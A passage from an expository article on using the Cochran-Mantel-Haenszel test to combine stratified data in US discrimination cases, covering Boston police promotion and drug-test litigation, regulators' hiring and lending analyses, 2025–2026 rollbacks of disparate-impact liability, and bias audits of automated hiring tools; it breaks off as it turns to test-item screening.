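The CMH test never compares a 2005 candidate with a 2008 candidate, which resolves the objections about Simpson's paradox and about candidates who were not competing for the same jobs. It also doesn't matter that one exam had higher average scores or more vacancies.

It only partly answers the point about different questions. The combined result could be significant even if there were no gap on the 2008 exam, the only one the sergeants could still challenge. That exam accounted for 4.4 of the combined shortfall of 7.3, so the result does not come mainly from 2005. The two odds ratios are almost identical, which suggests that the exams had similar effects, although samples this small could easily produce similar ratios by chance.

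Combining the exams cannot revive a barred claim. The 2005 exam accounts for about two-fifths of the shortfall, so a judge who relied on the combined statistic would be relying partly on decisions for which the city could no longer be liable. This was the District Court's strongest reason for keeping the 2005 results out of the calculation. The court still said it would consider that exam as background, and it later noted, as supporting evidence, that both exams had violated the four-fifths rule.

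The judge's question about the 1990s concerns who chooses the strata and when. Suppose an expert tests the 2008 exam first and adds the 2005 exam only if the first result is not significant. With two exams of these sizes, a fair employer would face a significant result about 8% of the time instead of 5%. Stratification does not correct for this. The expert can avoid the problem by choosing a rule before looking at the results, such as including every exam from the period the lawsuit covers.

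The CMH test also assumes that the strata are independent, but some officers sat both exams, and people who score badly on one exam often score badly on the next. Wiesen took care to account for these people, as the judge acknowledged. The counts in the opinion don't show how many there were, but based on those counts, the two exams' deviations would need a correlation of about 0.86 to bring the combined shortfall below 1.96 standard deviations. That would require nearly the same candidates to get nearly the same results, but officers who had become lieutenants after 2005 had no reason to take the exam again.

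Refusing to combine the exams did not save the city. Wiesen had also compared other results of the 2008 exam:

- Minority candidates passed at 74% of the white rate (p = .004).
- They scored 6.6 points lower on average (p = .0015).
- Those who did win promotion waited an average of 750 days longer (p = .001).

The city argued that only promotions counted. Judge Young disagreed, citing *Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 Supreme Court decision that an employer cannot defend a discriminatory test by pointing to its final hiring figures. The judge treated .05 as a convention rather than a strict cut-off, and held that a p-value of .052 alongside three clearly significant results was enough to show disparate impact. The city lost because it then failed to prove that the exam was sufficiently related to the job.

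The p-value of .052 depended partly on the choice of test. Under the CMH formula without the continuity correction, the 2008 shortfall alone is 2.13 standard deviations (p about 0.034), which exceeds the courts' customary threshold of two. The same data can therefore fall above or below the threshold depending on a technical choice that no statute or court decision settles.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

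A two-sided test counts a large gap in either direction as evidence against the null hypothesis, while a one-sided test counts only a gap in the direction the plaintiff alleges. Significance at the 5% level requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard deviations in a two-sided test and 1.645 in a one-sided test. The squared CMH statistic is two-sided because squaring removes the sign. For a one-sided version, the analyst takes the square root and restores the sign of the summed deviation. The shortfall of 2.67 standard deviations across the two Boston exams has a two-sided p-value of 0.008 and a one-sided p-value of 0.004.

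For the 2008 exam alone, the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test determined whether the p-value was below .05. Wiesen first used two-sided tests, calling them more conservative though less logically defensible. After the two extra promotions raised the two-sided p-value to .052, Wiesen switched to a one-sided test, which gave .027. The city's expert replied that a one-sided test assumes that minority candidates can never come out ahead.

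Plaintiffs can reasonably argue for the one-sided test because their lawsuit alleges a disadvantage to one group, and a surprisingly good result for that group would never lead a court to rule for them. But Title VII also protects the majority group, and both minority and white candidates had challenged Boston's police promotions over the years. If each group could sue on a one-sided 5% test, a fair employer would face a significant result from one of them 10% of the time, compared with 5% under two-sided tests.

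Appeals courts have not agreed on whether to use one-sided or two-sided tests. In *Palmer v. Shultz* (1987), a case about women in the US Foreign Service, the D.C. Circuit preferred two-sided tests, and Judge Young thought that most decisions also favored them. Some trial courts have allowed a one-sided test when the raw figures already show that an employer selects women at a lower rate. That reasoning is circular, because an analyst who checks which group is behind and then tests only in that direction will get false positives 10% of the time at a nominal 5% significance level.

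A better reason for a one-sided test has to come from outside the data. In the Boston case, that reason was testimony from experts on both sides that written multiple-choice exams tend to have a large adverse impact on minority candidates. Judge Young also considered the city's history of discrimination against minority officers. He was inclined to prefer the two-sided test because he was reluctant to assume that minority candidates could only do worse, but he found that the choice did not affect the outcome.

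### Eight years of one drug test

In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, allowed plaintiffs to combine data from different years. The Boston police tested officers' and cadets' hair for drugs every year and dismissed anyone with a confirmed positive result unless they accepted treatment and an unpaid suspension. The plaintiffs, most of them former officers, denied using cocaine and argued that the test gave false positives for types of hair common among Black people.

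| Year | Black employees positive | White employees positive | Black positives above the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 15 of 521 | 10 of 1,491 | 8.5 |
| 2000 | 4 of 537 | 3 of 1,467 | 2.1 |
| 2001 | 3 of 530 | 3 of 1,404 | 1.4 |
| 2002 | 15 of 532 | 4 of 1,375 | 9.7 |
| 2003 | 6 of 529 | 3 of 1,260 | 3.3 |
| 2004 | 4 of 522 | 4 of 1,260 | 1.7 |
| 2005 | 3 of 529 | 1 of 1,289 | 1.8 |
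| 2006 | 5 of 522 | 2 of 1,289 | 3.0 |
| All years | 55 of 4,222 | 30 of 10,835 | 31.5 |

The counts come from the opinion, and the last column applies the CMH formula to them. The court found a significant gap in at least three of the eight years. It noted that plaintiffs who had tested positive in the other years might need to combine the data in some way to sustain their claims. For the eight-year totals, it accepted the department's own calculation of 7.14 standard deviations.

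With years as strata, the CMH test gives 7.7 standard deviations and a common odds ratio of 4.9. The same formula applied to the totals gives 7.5 standard deviations. The results are close because the share of Black employees stayed between 26% and 30% throughout, so differences in test rates between years could not distort the pooled comparison much.

The department objected that it had tested many of the same people year after year, so the results were not independent. The First Circuit declined to consider the objection because the department had developed it only in a one-sentence footnote in an expert's report. The court observed that a proper argument would have to consider hiring, layoffs, and whether someone who tested negative one year was more likely to test negative the next.

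The objection that the years were correlated was sound in principle, because if the same people got the same results every year, eight years of data would contain no more information than one. But even with perfect correlation, the surplus of 31.5 positive tests would still be 2.8 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a sum can't exceed the sum of the separate standard deviations, which is 11.1 for these eight years. The real correlation was probably much weaker, since an employee who tested positive often left the force and could not test positive again.

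An analyst worried about unequal or unusual years could use Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which statisticians had suggested for employment data by 1982. It ranks the yearly gaps by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. All eight of Boston's gaps are in the same direction, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.008. The test wastes information by ignoring how many people each year's result covers. It is useless for two exams because the smallest possible two-sided p-value is then 0.5.

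Combining so many tests can make almost any difference statistically significant. About 98.7% of Black employees and 99.7% of white employees passed, and the department argued that this gap was too small to matter and easily satisfied the four-fifths rule. The court gave the example of a coin that lands on tails 50.1% of the time in a million flips, which is a statistically significant result even though it differs from a fair coin's by only one flip in a thousand. But the court refused to require a minimum size for the disparity, because it could find no objective way to set one and because employers can still defend a practice as necessary for the job. It ruled that the plaintiffs had shown a disparate impact and left the department to justify the test.

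In Boston's drug-test case, the plaintiffs challenged one hair test that had the same basic elements every year, and the department agreed that it was a single employment practice. In the lieutenants' case, the exams had different questions, and one of them was outside the lawsuit. These differences would matter to a court, but the CMH test combines eight years of one practice the same way it combines two separate practices, so the lawyers have to establish that the strata belong together.

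### When each exam is significant on its own

In a parallel case, *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (1st Cir. 2016), officers who had failed to become sergeants sued over exams from the same years. In 2005, Boston promoted 9 of 224 Black and Hispanic candidates and 57 of 401 others. In 2008, it promoted 1 of 213 Black and Hispanic candidates and 25 of 291 others.

Each year's shortfall is about 4 standard deviations by the CMH formula, so combining the years was unnecessary. The combined shortfall is 5.6 standard deviations, with a common odds ratio of 0.18. All parties agreed that the exams had a disparate impact in Boston.

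| Standard deviations from the expected count | Stratified by exam or year | Totals added up |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenants' exams (*Smith*) | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Drug tests (*Jones*) | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Sergeants' exams (*Lopez*) | 5.6 | 5.7 |

Combining the totals slightly exaggerates the gap among candidates for sergeant and understates it among candidates for lieutenant. It exaggerates the sergeant gap because Black and Hispanic officers made up a larger share of the candidates in 2008, when the city promoted only 5% of all candidates, than in 2005, when it promoted 11%. Using totals instead of strata would not have changed whether the gap was statistically significant in any of the three cases, but it took both calculations to establish that.

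Boston lost the lieutenants' case because it could not justify the exam. A year later it won the sergeants' case, even though the statistics against it were much stronger. The trial judge accepted expert testimony that the sergeants' exams, together with a rating of candidates' education and experience, were "minimally valid" for choosing sergeants. The judge also found that the officers had not identified an equally good alternative with less disparate impact. The appeals court upheld both findings over a dissent.

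Several smaller employers that used the same state-developed exam denied that their own figures showed any disparate impact. The trial judge agreed, and the First Circuit did not need to review that ruling. Each city was a separate defendant that answered for its own promotions, and a significant combined result from a CMH test could not show whether the gap was in Lowell, Worcester or Springfield. The combined cannery figures likewise could not distinguish Bumble Bee from Red Salmon. The test otherwise looks ideal for these data, since each city could be a stratum and most had too few candidates for a separate result.

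### Class actions and the search for a common pattern

When all the workplaces belong to one employer, plaintiffs may try to sue as a class. A federal court will certify a class action only if, among other requirements, its members share a question of law or fact that the court can answer for all of them at once. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue the retailer together over pay and promotion. Wal-Mart left most of those decisions to local managers, and five of the nine justices held that the women had not identified anything that linked millions of separate decisions.

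The majority's reasoning was partly statistical. The women's main expert had found gaps by region, but a regional gap could come from a few stores and would not show that women were worse off in each one. The majority also wrote that, as a legal matter, even a gap in all 3,400 of the company's stores would not have been enough, because managers could have produced it in different ways and for different reasons. The women needed to identify a specific practice, or offer strong proof of a general policy of discrimination, that linked those decisions.

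The plaintiffs then narrowed the class to women in Wal-Mart's California regions, but a federal judge refused to certify it in 2013. *Statistical issues arising in class action cases* (Gastwirth and Miao, 2016) reanalysed the statistical evidence from this second round.

Miao and Gastwirth (2024), in *The Application of the Likelihood Ratio Test and the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Test*, write that many important discrimination cases are effectively decided when the plaintiffs ask the court to certify a class. Yet courts have no formal procedure or government guideline for deciding whether a practice disadvantages most members of a proposed class. Miao and Gastwirth suggest using a one-sided CMH test together with a slightly modified likelihood ratio test. In general, a likelihood ratio test compares how probable the data are under two assumptions, such as one odds ratio for all stores and a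 separate odds ratio for each store.

Two hypothetical companies show why the CMH test is not enough by itself. Each has ten stores, and every store has 40 women and 40 men competing for 20 promotions. At Company A, every store promotes 8 women and 12 men. At Company B, eight stores each promote 10 women and 10 men, while the other two each promote 20 men and no women.

| | Company A | Company B |
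|---|---|---|
| Women promoted, all stores | 80 of 400 | 80 of 400 |
| Men promoted, all stores | 120 of 400 | 120 of 400 |
| Women promoted minus expected | −20 | −20 |
| CMH statistic | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Likelihood ratio statistic for different odds ratios | 0 | 58.3 |

The CMH test cannot distinguish these companies. At Company A, every store has the same modest gap, about one standard deviation, and no woman could prove much from her own store's figures. At Company B, four-fifths of the women work in stores that promoted women and men equally. The likelihood ratio statistic has nine degrees of freedom, so a value of 58.3 is very strong evidence that Company B's stores differ from one another. A lawyer for the women at Company A could use both results to argue that the pattern is common to the whole company. If each store made only a few promotions,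 however, a non-significant homogeneity test would be weak support for that argument.

Miao and Gastwirth applied their tests to data from several real cases and often found a common pattern of disparity, although the courts had denied class certification on the evidence before them. If that evidence consisted of regional averages, a store-by-store analysis might have answered the statistical part of the objection in *Wal-Mart*. But many of these lawsuits concern pay, which is not a yes-or-no outcome. An analyst could classify people as above or below the median pay for their job, but that would discard most of the information about the size of the pay gaps.

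The tests cannot satisfy the legal part of the objection because they use only the outcomes of decisions, not how managers reached them. Stores that all followed a biased rating form could produce the same counts as stores whose managers each preferred men for their own reasons. Miao and Gastwirth could therefore be right that women were consistently worse off across a company's stores, and a court could still be right, under *Wal-Mart*, to refuse class certification. Plaintiffs would have to connect the pattern to something the managers shared, such as a promotion test, a rating form or an instruction from head office.

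## How regulators test for group disparities

US regulators have mostly relied on simpler comparisons than the CMH test. The adverse-impact provisions of the Uniform Guidelines do not mention it, and neither does the chapter on hiring data in the federal contract-compliance manual. When researchers asked people who work on fair lending how they test for disparate impact, they mostly cited ratios and averages for whole groups. Regulators do try to compare similar people, usually by splitting up the hiring process, reading individual loan files or running a regression.

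### Hiring figures under the Uniform Guidelines

The Code of Federal Regulations still contained the Guidelines in June 2026. Under them, an employer first looks at the total selection process for a job. If the total shows adverse impact, the employer then examines each component, such as a test or an interview. If it doesn't, federal agencies usually leave the components alone. Exceptions include height requirements that courts have already found unrelated to similar jobs. This "bottom line" policy only describes how the agencies use their discretion, and under *Connecticut v. Teal* it is not a defence in court.

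Under a 1978 provision, if an employer's figures suggest adverse impact but are based on numbers too small to be reliable, agencies may also consider figures from a longer period, or from places that used the same procedure in similar circumstances. The provision does not explain how to combine these figures, which is the problem the CMH test was designed for. An employer that simply adds them up risks Simpson's paradox.

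An analyst could apply the four-fifths rule to a stratified ratio instead of the ratio from the combined totals. For the invented employer with two job openings, the Mantel-Haenszel rate ratio is 0.80, which is on the threshold, while the combined ratio passes easily.

### Splitting the hiring process into steps

OFCCP, which audited federal contractors, had more detailed procedures. Contractors reported their applicants and hires for each job group or job title, normally over a year. The agency began with an impact-ratio analysis, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. A job group can include several titles and dozens of vacancies, some much harder to get than others, so its combined totals can mislead. A CMH test with each vacancy as a stratum would avoid this problem if most vacancies attracted applicants from both groups.

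The result also depends on who counts as an applicant. For online recruitment, OFCCP's rules counted people only if they had expressed interest through the internet, the contractor had considered them for a particular position, they appeared to have the basic qualifications, and they had not withdrawn. This kept unread CVs out of the calculation, but it also removed everyone who lacked a "basic" qualification, so an analyst who wanted to challenge that qualification had to add those people back.

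If the first comparison suggested a problem, investigators mapped the hiring process and looked for steps that could eliminate candidates. OFCCP's *2M Employment Activity Data Requirements*, the manual's chapter on this stage, gives the example of an employer that requires a high-school diploma, then a written test, then an interview. The pool for each step consisted of the people who reached it, so the interview pool in this example would contain only applicants who had a diploma and passed the test. Investigators compared the groups' pass rates at each step and measured significance "by standard deviations or another method", which allowed but did not require the CMH test.

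Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply to such an employer:

| Step | Women who passed | Men who passed | Women's shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diploma | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 0 |
| Written test | 110 of 180 (61%) | 126 of 180 (70%) | 1.8 |
| Interview | 27 of 110 (25%) | 44 of 126 (35%) | 1.7 |
| Whole process | 27 of 200 (13.5%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 2.2 |

The gap between the groups is significant over the whole process but not at any single step. Treating the three steps as strata in a CMH test also gives a shortfall of 2.2 standard deviations. The test is valid even though the same people appear in several strata, because each step compares only the people still under consideration. Mantel used the same idea in 1966 to compare the survival of two groups of patients, treating everyone still alive at each date as a stratum. However, a disparate-impact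 claim normally depends on identifying which step caused the gap, and the combined result does not show this.

OFCCP told investigators to examine objective criteria, such as a diploma, before subjective ones, such as leadership skills. They first had to confirm that the contractor had actually used each criterion. If many of the people hired did not meet it, investigators could discount the contractor's explanation. Applying a criterion to one group but not another was disparate treatment. Investigators tested a criterion for adverse impact only if the contractor had applied it uniformly. If the contractor had weighed several criteria together and nobody could separate their effects, investigators tested the combined result.

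The chapter misinterprets non-significant results. It states that if the gap in selection rates under subjective criteria is not significant, those criteria are "highly unlikely" to have caused discrimination. In the example above, women pass the interview at only 70% of the men's rate, and with four times as many people the same gap would be significant, at about 3.5 standard deviations. An investigator who followed the manual literally would clear the interview at a small employer but not an identical interview at a larger one.

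### Expert advice and the 2020 thresholds

The most direct advice on combining employment data came from outside government. In 2010 the Center for Corporate Equality, an employers' association, published a report on best practices in adverse-impact analysis by a committee of about 70 experts. The committee considered the Mantel-Haenszel method suitable for combining data from different jobs, places or periods, but only if the jobs and the selection process were similar enough. It also recommended considering both statistical and practical significance instead of relying on the four-fifths rule alone. The report did not bind any agency, and its sponsor represented the companies that OFCCP audited. Its advice on combining data still favors neither side, because stratification can reveal a gap or remove one.

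OFCCP wrote statistical thresholds into its regulations in November 2020. Before it could send a contractor a formal notice of possible discrimination, it normally needed three things:

- a disparity of at least two standard deviations, or a p-value below .05, or some other numerical comparison of similar people
- a finding that the disparity was also large enough to matter in practice
- supporting evidence of another kind, such as interviews or documents suggesting intent, or, in a disparate-impact case, the specific practice responsible

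The rule referred to tests that control for the main measurable factors employers use. A CMH test with suitable strata or a regression would meet that description. Employers wanted the rule because it told them in advance what evidence the agency needed. OFCCP withdrew these requirements in 2023, arguing that they delayed cases and forced it to meet a rigid standard at an early stage. Neither version of the rule addressed the choice of strata, which can move a result across the two-standard-deviation threshold more easily than most other technical choices.

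### How bank examiners compare loan files

The EEOC acts almost entirely on complaints from workers, but financial regulators can inspect lenders routinely, even when they don't suspect discrimination. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen et al., 2026) describes this power as the main difference between lending regulation and other areas of civil rights law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers all types of credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages. Lenders must also report data on individual mortgage applications, including applicants' race and sex.

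The procedures that the federal banking agencies adopted jointly in 2009 let examiners compare applicants' files by hand. Examiners concentrate on marginal cases, because almost any lender approves excellent applicants and rejects clearly unqualified ones. They look for the weakest approved applicants in one group, such as white applicants, and use them as a benchmark. If the lender approved a white applicant whose debt payments took 44% of income but rejected a Black applicant with the same credit score whose payments took 41%, it has to explain why. Examiners also check whether loan officers helped only some applicants explain a missed payment.

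A comparative file review resembles a CMH test with very narrow strata, but it can uncover a single unjustified rejection, which a CMH test cannot. Examiners look for the strongest rejected applicants in one group and the weakest approved applicants in the other, so the number of mismatches they find does not measure how often the lender discriminates. Even a fair lender that makes random mistakes will produce some mismatches. To find out whether the mistakes favour one group, the examiner has to repeat the search with the groups reversed, or compare the groups' rates in a random sample.

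When a lender has many applications, examiners often use regression. They can use it to account for credit score, debt, income and loan size together, and to analyse interest rates as well as approvals.

### What lenders test for themselves

Examinations also influence what lenders do between visits. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people, including engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators, from dozens of organizations. Everyone who worked at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated fair-lending unit. The unit usually began by rating each model's risk and reserved the most thorough testing for models used to decide who gets a loan and at what price.

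To prevent disparate treatment, firms reviewed the information that went into a model. Some sorted variables into green, yellow and red lists, according to whether they had a defensible connection with creditworthiness or might stand in for race. To look for disparate impact, participants described three measures:

- The adverse impact ratio is the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, applied to approvals.
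- The standardized mean difference is the gap between the groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A lender can use it before it has decided on a cut-off.
- A marginal effect is the difference in the chance of approval associated with belonging to a group, usually estimated with a regression.

A lender can calculate any of these within credit bands, but the first two are usually totals for the whole group. Such totals are a reasonable way to detect disparate impact, because a credit score may itself be the practice in question, but they are poor evidence that a lender treated similar people differently. In the earlier example of a broad credit band, the adverse impact ratio is 0.80 even though the lender treated people in each half of the band identically.

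One institution compared its model's predicted default rates for Black and white borrowers with their past default rates. If the model did not widen the historical gap, the institution considered the model low-risk. This check can show whether the predictions are accurate on average for each group, but not whether applicants with the same risk get the same decision. It also assumes that past defaults are a fair benchmark, although some borrowers may have defaulted because they were charged higher interest rates.

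Outside mortgage lending, most lenders don't know applicants' race. Many therefore use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described the method in a white paper, and many firms took this as tacit approval. A CMH test could use these probabilities to estimate the counts in each stratum, but the usual variance formula would be wrong because it treats group membership as known.

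Participants said regulators expected lenders to test their models and to look for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning one that performs about as well with a smaller gap between groups. But regulators had not specified which measure to use or how much accuracy a lender should give up. Most firms removed one variable at a time and retrained the model. A few built thousands of versions and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best. Others accepted almost no loss of accuracy. Two participants found this inconsistent, because the same firms let a model's performance decline by several per cent before retraining it for other reasons.

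Examinations motivated this work far more than lawsuits did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". The lack of detailed rules also allowed firms to do little. An engineer reported that firms mostly tested for disparities by race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law covers other characteristics.

Black and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks, and about two-thirds of the people they approached did not take part. The interviews are good evidence of which methods exist in the industry, but not of how common each one is. Firms with weak programmes may also have been less willing to talk.

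### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019, a software developer complained publicly that Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and published its report in March 2021.

The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York, using regression to compare women and men with similar credit characteristics. It found generally similar outcomes and no violation of fair-lending law, but it criticized the bank's customer service and its failure to explain decisions clearly.

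The complaints compared spouses, but the bank had assessed each applicant individually. Spouses who share a home and a bank account can have very different credit records. If one holds the loans and credit cards and the other is only an authorized user, the authorized user may have a much thinner record. The report called the belief that spouses must get equal terms a common misunderstanding.

An analyst could have examined the approvals with a CMH test, using bands of credit score and income as strata. Credit limits are amounts, so analyzing them would have required a regression or a generalized version of the test. Either method would support a conclusion about applicants with similar records, but it could not settle whether the records themselves were tainted variables that put women at an unfair disadvantage, for example because couples had traditionally put loans in the husband's name.

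### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On 21 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, which OFCCP had used to review contractors for race and sex discrimination. OFCCP kept its duties under laws on disability and veterans. Seventeen months later, the Code of Federal Regulations still listed the order as part of the authority for the contractors' version of the Uniform Guidelines.

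A second order, in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory. The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion against the EEOC's guidelines in June 2026, but neither an executive order nor a legal opinion can repeal Title VII. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that workers can still bring private disparate-impact claims and that state-law claims survive. In a note to clients, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the opinion's arguments to defend such cases.

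Employers that stop testing for unequal outcomes now risk having private plaintiffs find a disparity first, but those that test and then change their procedures because of the racial results risk accusations of disparate treatment.

The change in lending went further, because the CFPB rewrote its regulation. ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. Since 1977 the regulation had also recognized disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". The bureau proposed removing the test in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the change as proposed on 22 April 2026. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026), states that ECOA does not authorize disparate-impact liability. Its effective date was 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (GAO, 2026), a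 review by Congress's audit office.

The legal argument is mainly about the wording of ECOA. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and it gave weight to the act's language about the consequences of actions. The bureau relied on that decision and found no such language in ECOA. It also gave little weight to the congressional reports behind the old effects test, reasoning that statutory text matters more than legislative history.

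Opponents replied that the Supreme Court had used the words "on the basis of" when it described disparate impact in *Griggs*. They also noted that ECOA requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when awarding punitive damages. That requirement would make little sense if every violation had to be intentional, although supporters of the rule could answer that a lender can treat people differently without meaning to break the law. Congress had also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

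The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. One federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has held that it does, and two others have assumed so without deciding. The bureau's interpretation does not bind the courts, which have the final say on what a statute means.

The two sides also disagree about how lenders respond to the threat of liability. The bureau feared that lenders would consider race when designing policies, to avoid unequal results, or would avoid useful innovations because they could not predict the effect on each group. Opponents said the bureau had given no examples of lenders considering race in this way. They also argued that intent is hard to prove, especially when an AI model makes the decision, and that a disparate impact claim is often the only practical way to challenge such a model.

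Interviews by Black and colleagues offer some evidence on the bureau's first concern. Many lenders did not let the people who built their models see applicants' race or sex, or even the results of the bias tests. One lender let its modellers use an automatic bias estimator but limited the number of runs, because someone who tried 150 versions could end up using race indirectly. The pressure the bureau described was therefore real enough for lenders to guard against it, but many were so strict that their modellers had trouble correcting disparities.

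Supporters and opponents both wanted a clear standard for measuring disparate impact. Industry groups complained that examiners measured it inconsistently, and several of the fair-lending specialists whom Black and colleagues interviewed also wanted a clear standard. A published method could have addressed that complaint without abolishing liability. The CFPB estimated that its rule would reduce lenders' costs but had no data to say by how much. It acknowledged that some consumers might lose legal protection or find it harder to get credit.

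The rule affects mortgages less than credit cards, car loans and small-business loans, because the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages. Under the rule, the bureau now has to prove disparate treatment, so comparisons within strata, including the CMH test, become more relevant than approval ratios for whole groups.

### Lawsuits and state enforcement

Opponents have challenged the CFPB's rule in at least two federal courts. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, test lending models for discrimination, so the rule also threatens their business. In October, the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed another suit in Massachusetts.

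Rouzer (2026), writing for one of the organizations that represent the plaintiffs, sets out their case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Rouzer cites evidence that lenders in 2023 still rejected applicants of colour for mortgages more often than white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Because this association is conditional on those factors, it is more persuasive than a raw gap in rejection rates, although the analysis may have left out other factors. It does not by itself show whether a lender treats applicants differently by race or applies a neutral rule that has unequal effects.

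States can still enforce their own laws. Fourteen attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would do so in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule that took effect in late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to block it, and its lawyers called the state's system the "most expansive and aggressive" in the country (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The lenders argue that complying would require race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If that argument succeeds, it could weaken similar laws in other states.

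### Audit rules for automated decisions

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates that it will use the tool.

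The audit requires only overall ratios. For a tool that selects or rejects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scored above the median. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city set no pass mark and does not require a significance test or a comparison within each job.

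Several employers that use the same tool may also combine their data. This makes small groups easier to study, but it can produce seriously misleading ratios. Suppose a call centre and a software company both use one screening tool:

| | Women advanced | Men advanced | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 480 of 800 (60%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Software company | 20 of 200 (10%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 0.50 |
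| Combined audit | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 1.56 |

The tool advances women at a lower rate than men at both companies, but the published audit would give women an impact ratio of 1 and men a ratio of 0.64, which suggests that the tool disadvantages men. In a CMH test with the companies as strata, the number of women advanced is 48 below the expected number, or 6.2 standard deviations, and the Mantel-Haenszel rate ratio is 0.70. The city could prevent the audit's error by requiring separate counts for each employer and job, without making auditors control for disputed qualifications.

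The published summaries allow one limited form of stratification because they must give the number of people and the selection rate for each combination of sex and race. A reader can compare Black women with white women and Black men with white men, then combine the two comparisons in a CMH test. Stratifying by job is possible only if the auditor publishes separate counts for each job.

Supporters of simple ratios can reasonably argue that they are cheap, easy to understand and hard to manipulate, whereas an employer that can choose its own control factors may choose ones that make the disparity disappear. Critics object that the ratios can overstate or understate a disparity, and that the law covers too few tools because an employer can decide that its software does not "substantially" assist a decision.

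Colorado's AI statute, as passed in 2024, was broader. It required companies that used high-risk AI systems for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful unequal impact, and to assess each system at least once a year. It did not require any particular statistical test, so a company could have used overall ratios, a stratified comparison or a regression. Supporters wanted companies to look for discrimination before anyone was harmed. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations. He noted that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent, and he worried that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. Legislators later postponed the statute's start from February to June 2026.

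In 2023, Colorado's insurance division published a much more specific draft regulation. It would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and use regression to look for gaps in approvals and prices. Insurers could have controlled for a short list of factors, such as age, tobacco use and the type of policy. Limiting the controls allows a comparison of similar applicants without letting each company choose whichever factors remove the gap. One person Black and colleagues interviewed had seen no regular bias testing in insurance and doubted that insurers would do it unless the law required it.

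Compliance with New York City's law has been poor even though the required calculation is simple. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. It could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered. The city's enforcement department relied mainly on complaints, and New York's State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the department had received only two in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Complaints are a weak way to enforce such a law because candidates can seldom tell that software has rejected them, let alone whether it rejects one group more often. Bank examiners can supervise routinely without waiting for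 a complaint, but Black and colleagues note that recent proposals on algorithmic discrimination almost never include routine supervision.

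## Screening test questions among people with equal scores

Courts and regulators use the CMH test only occasionally, but testing companies run it routinely on exam questions to look for differential item functioning (DIF). DIF occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question, or "item", correctly. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces this definition to a 1979 paper by the testing researcher Scheuneman. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) calls a raw gap between groups "impact" and stresses the need to "compare the comparable". Impact alone does not show DIF, because it can come from unequal schooling as well as from a faulty question.

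Nobody can observe ability directly, so analysts usually match people on their total score on the same test.

### One table for each score

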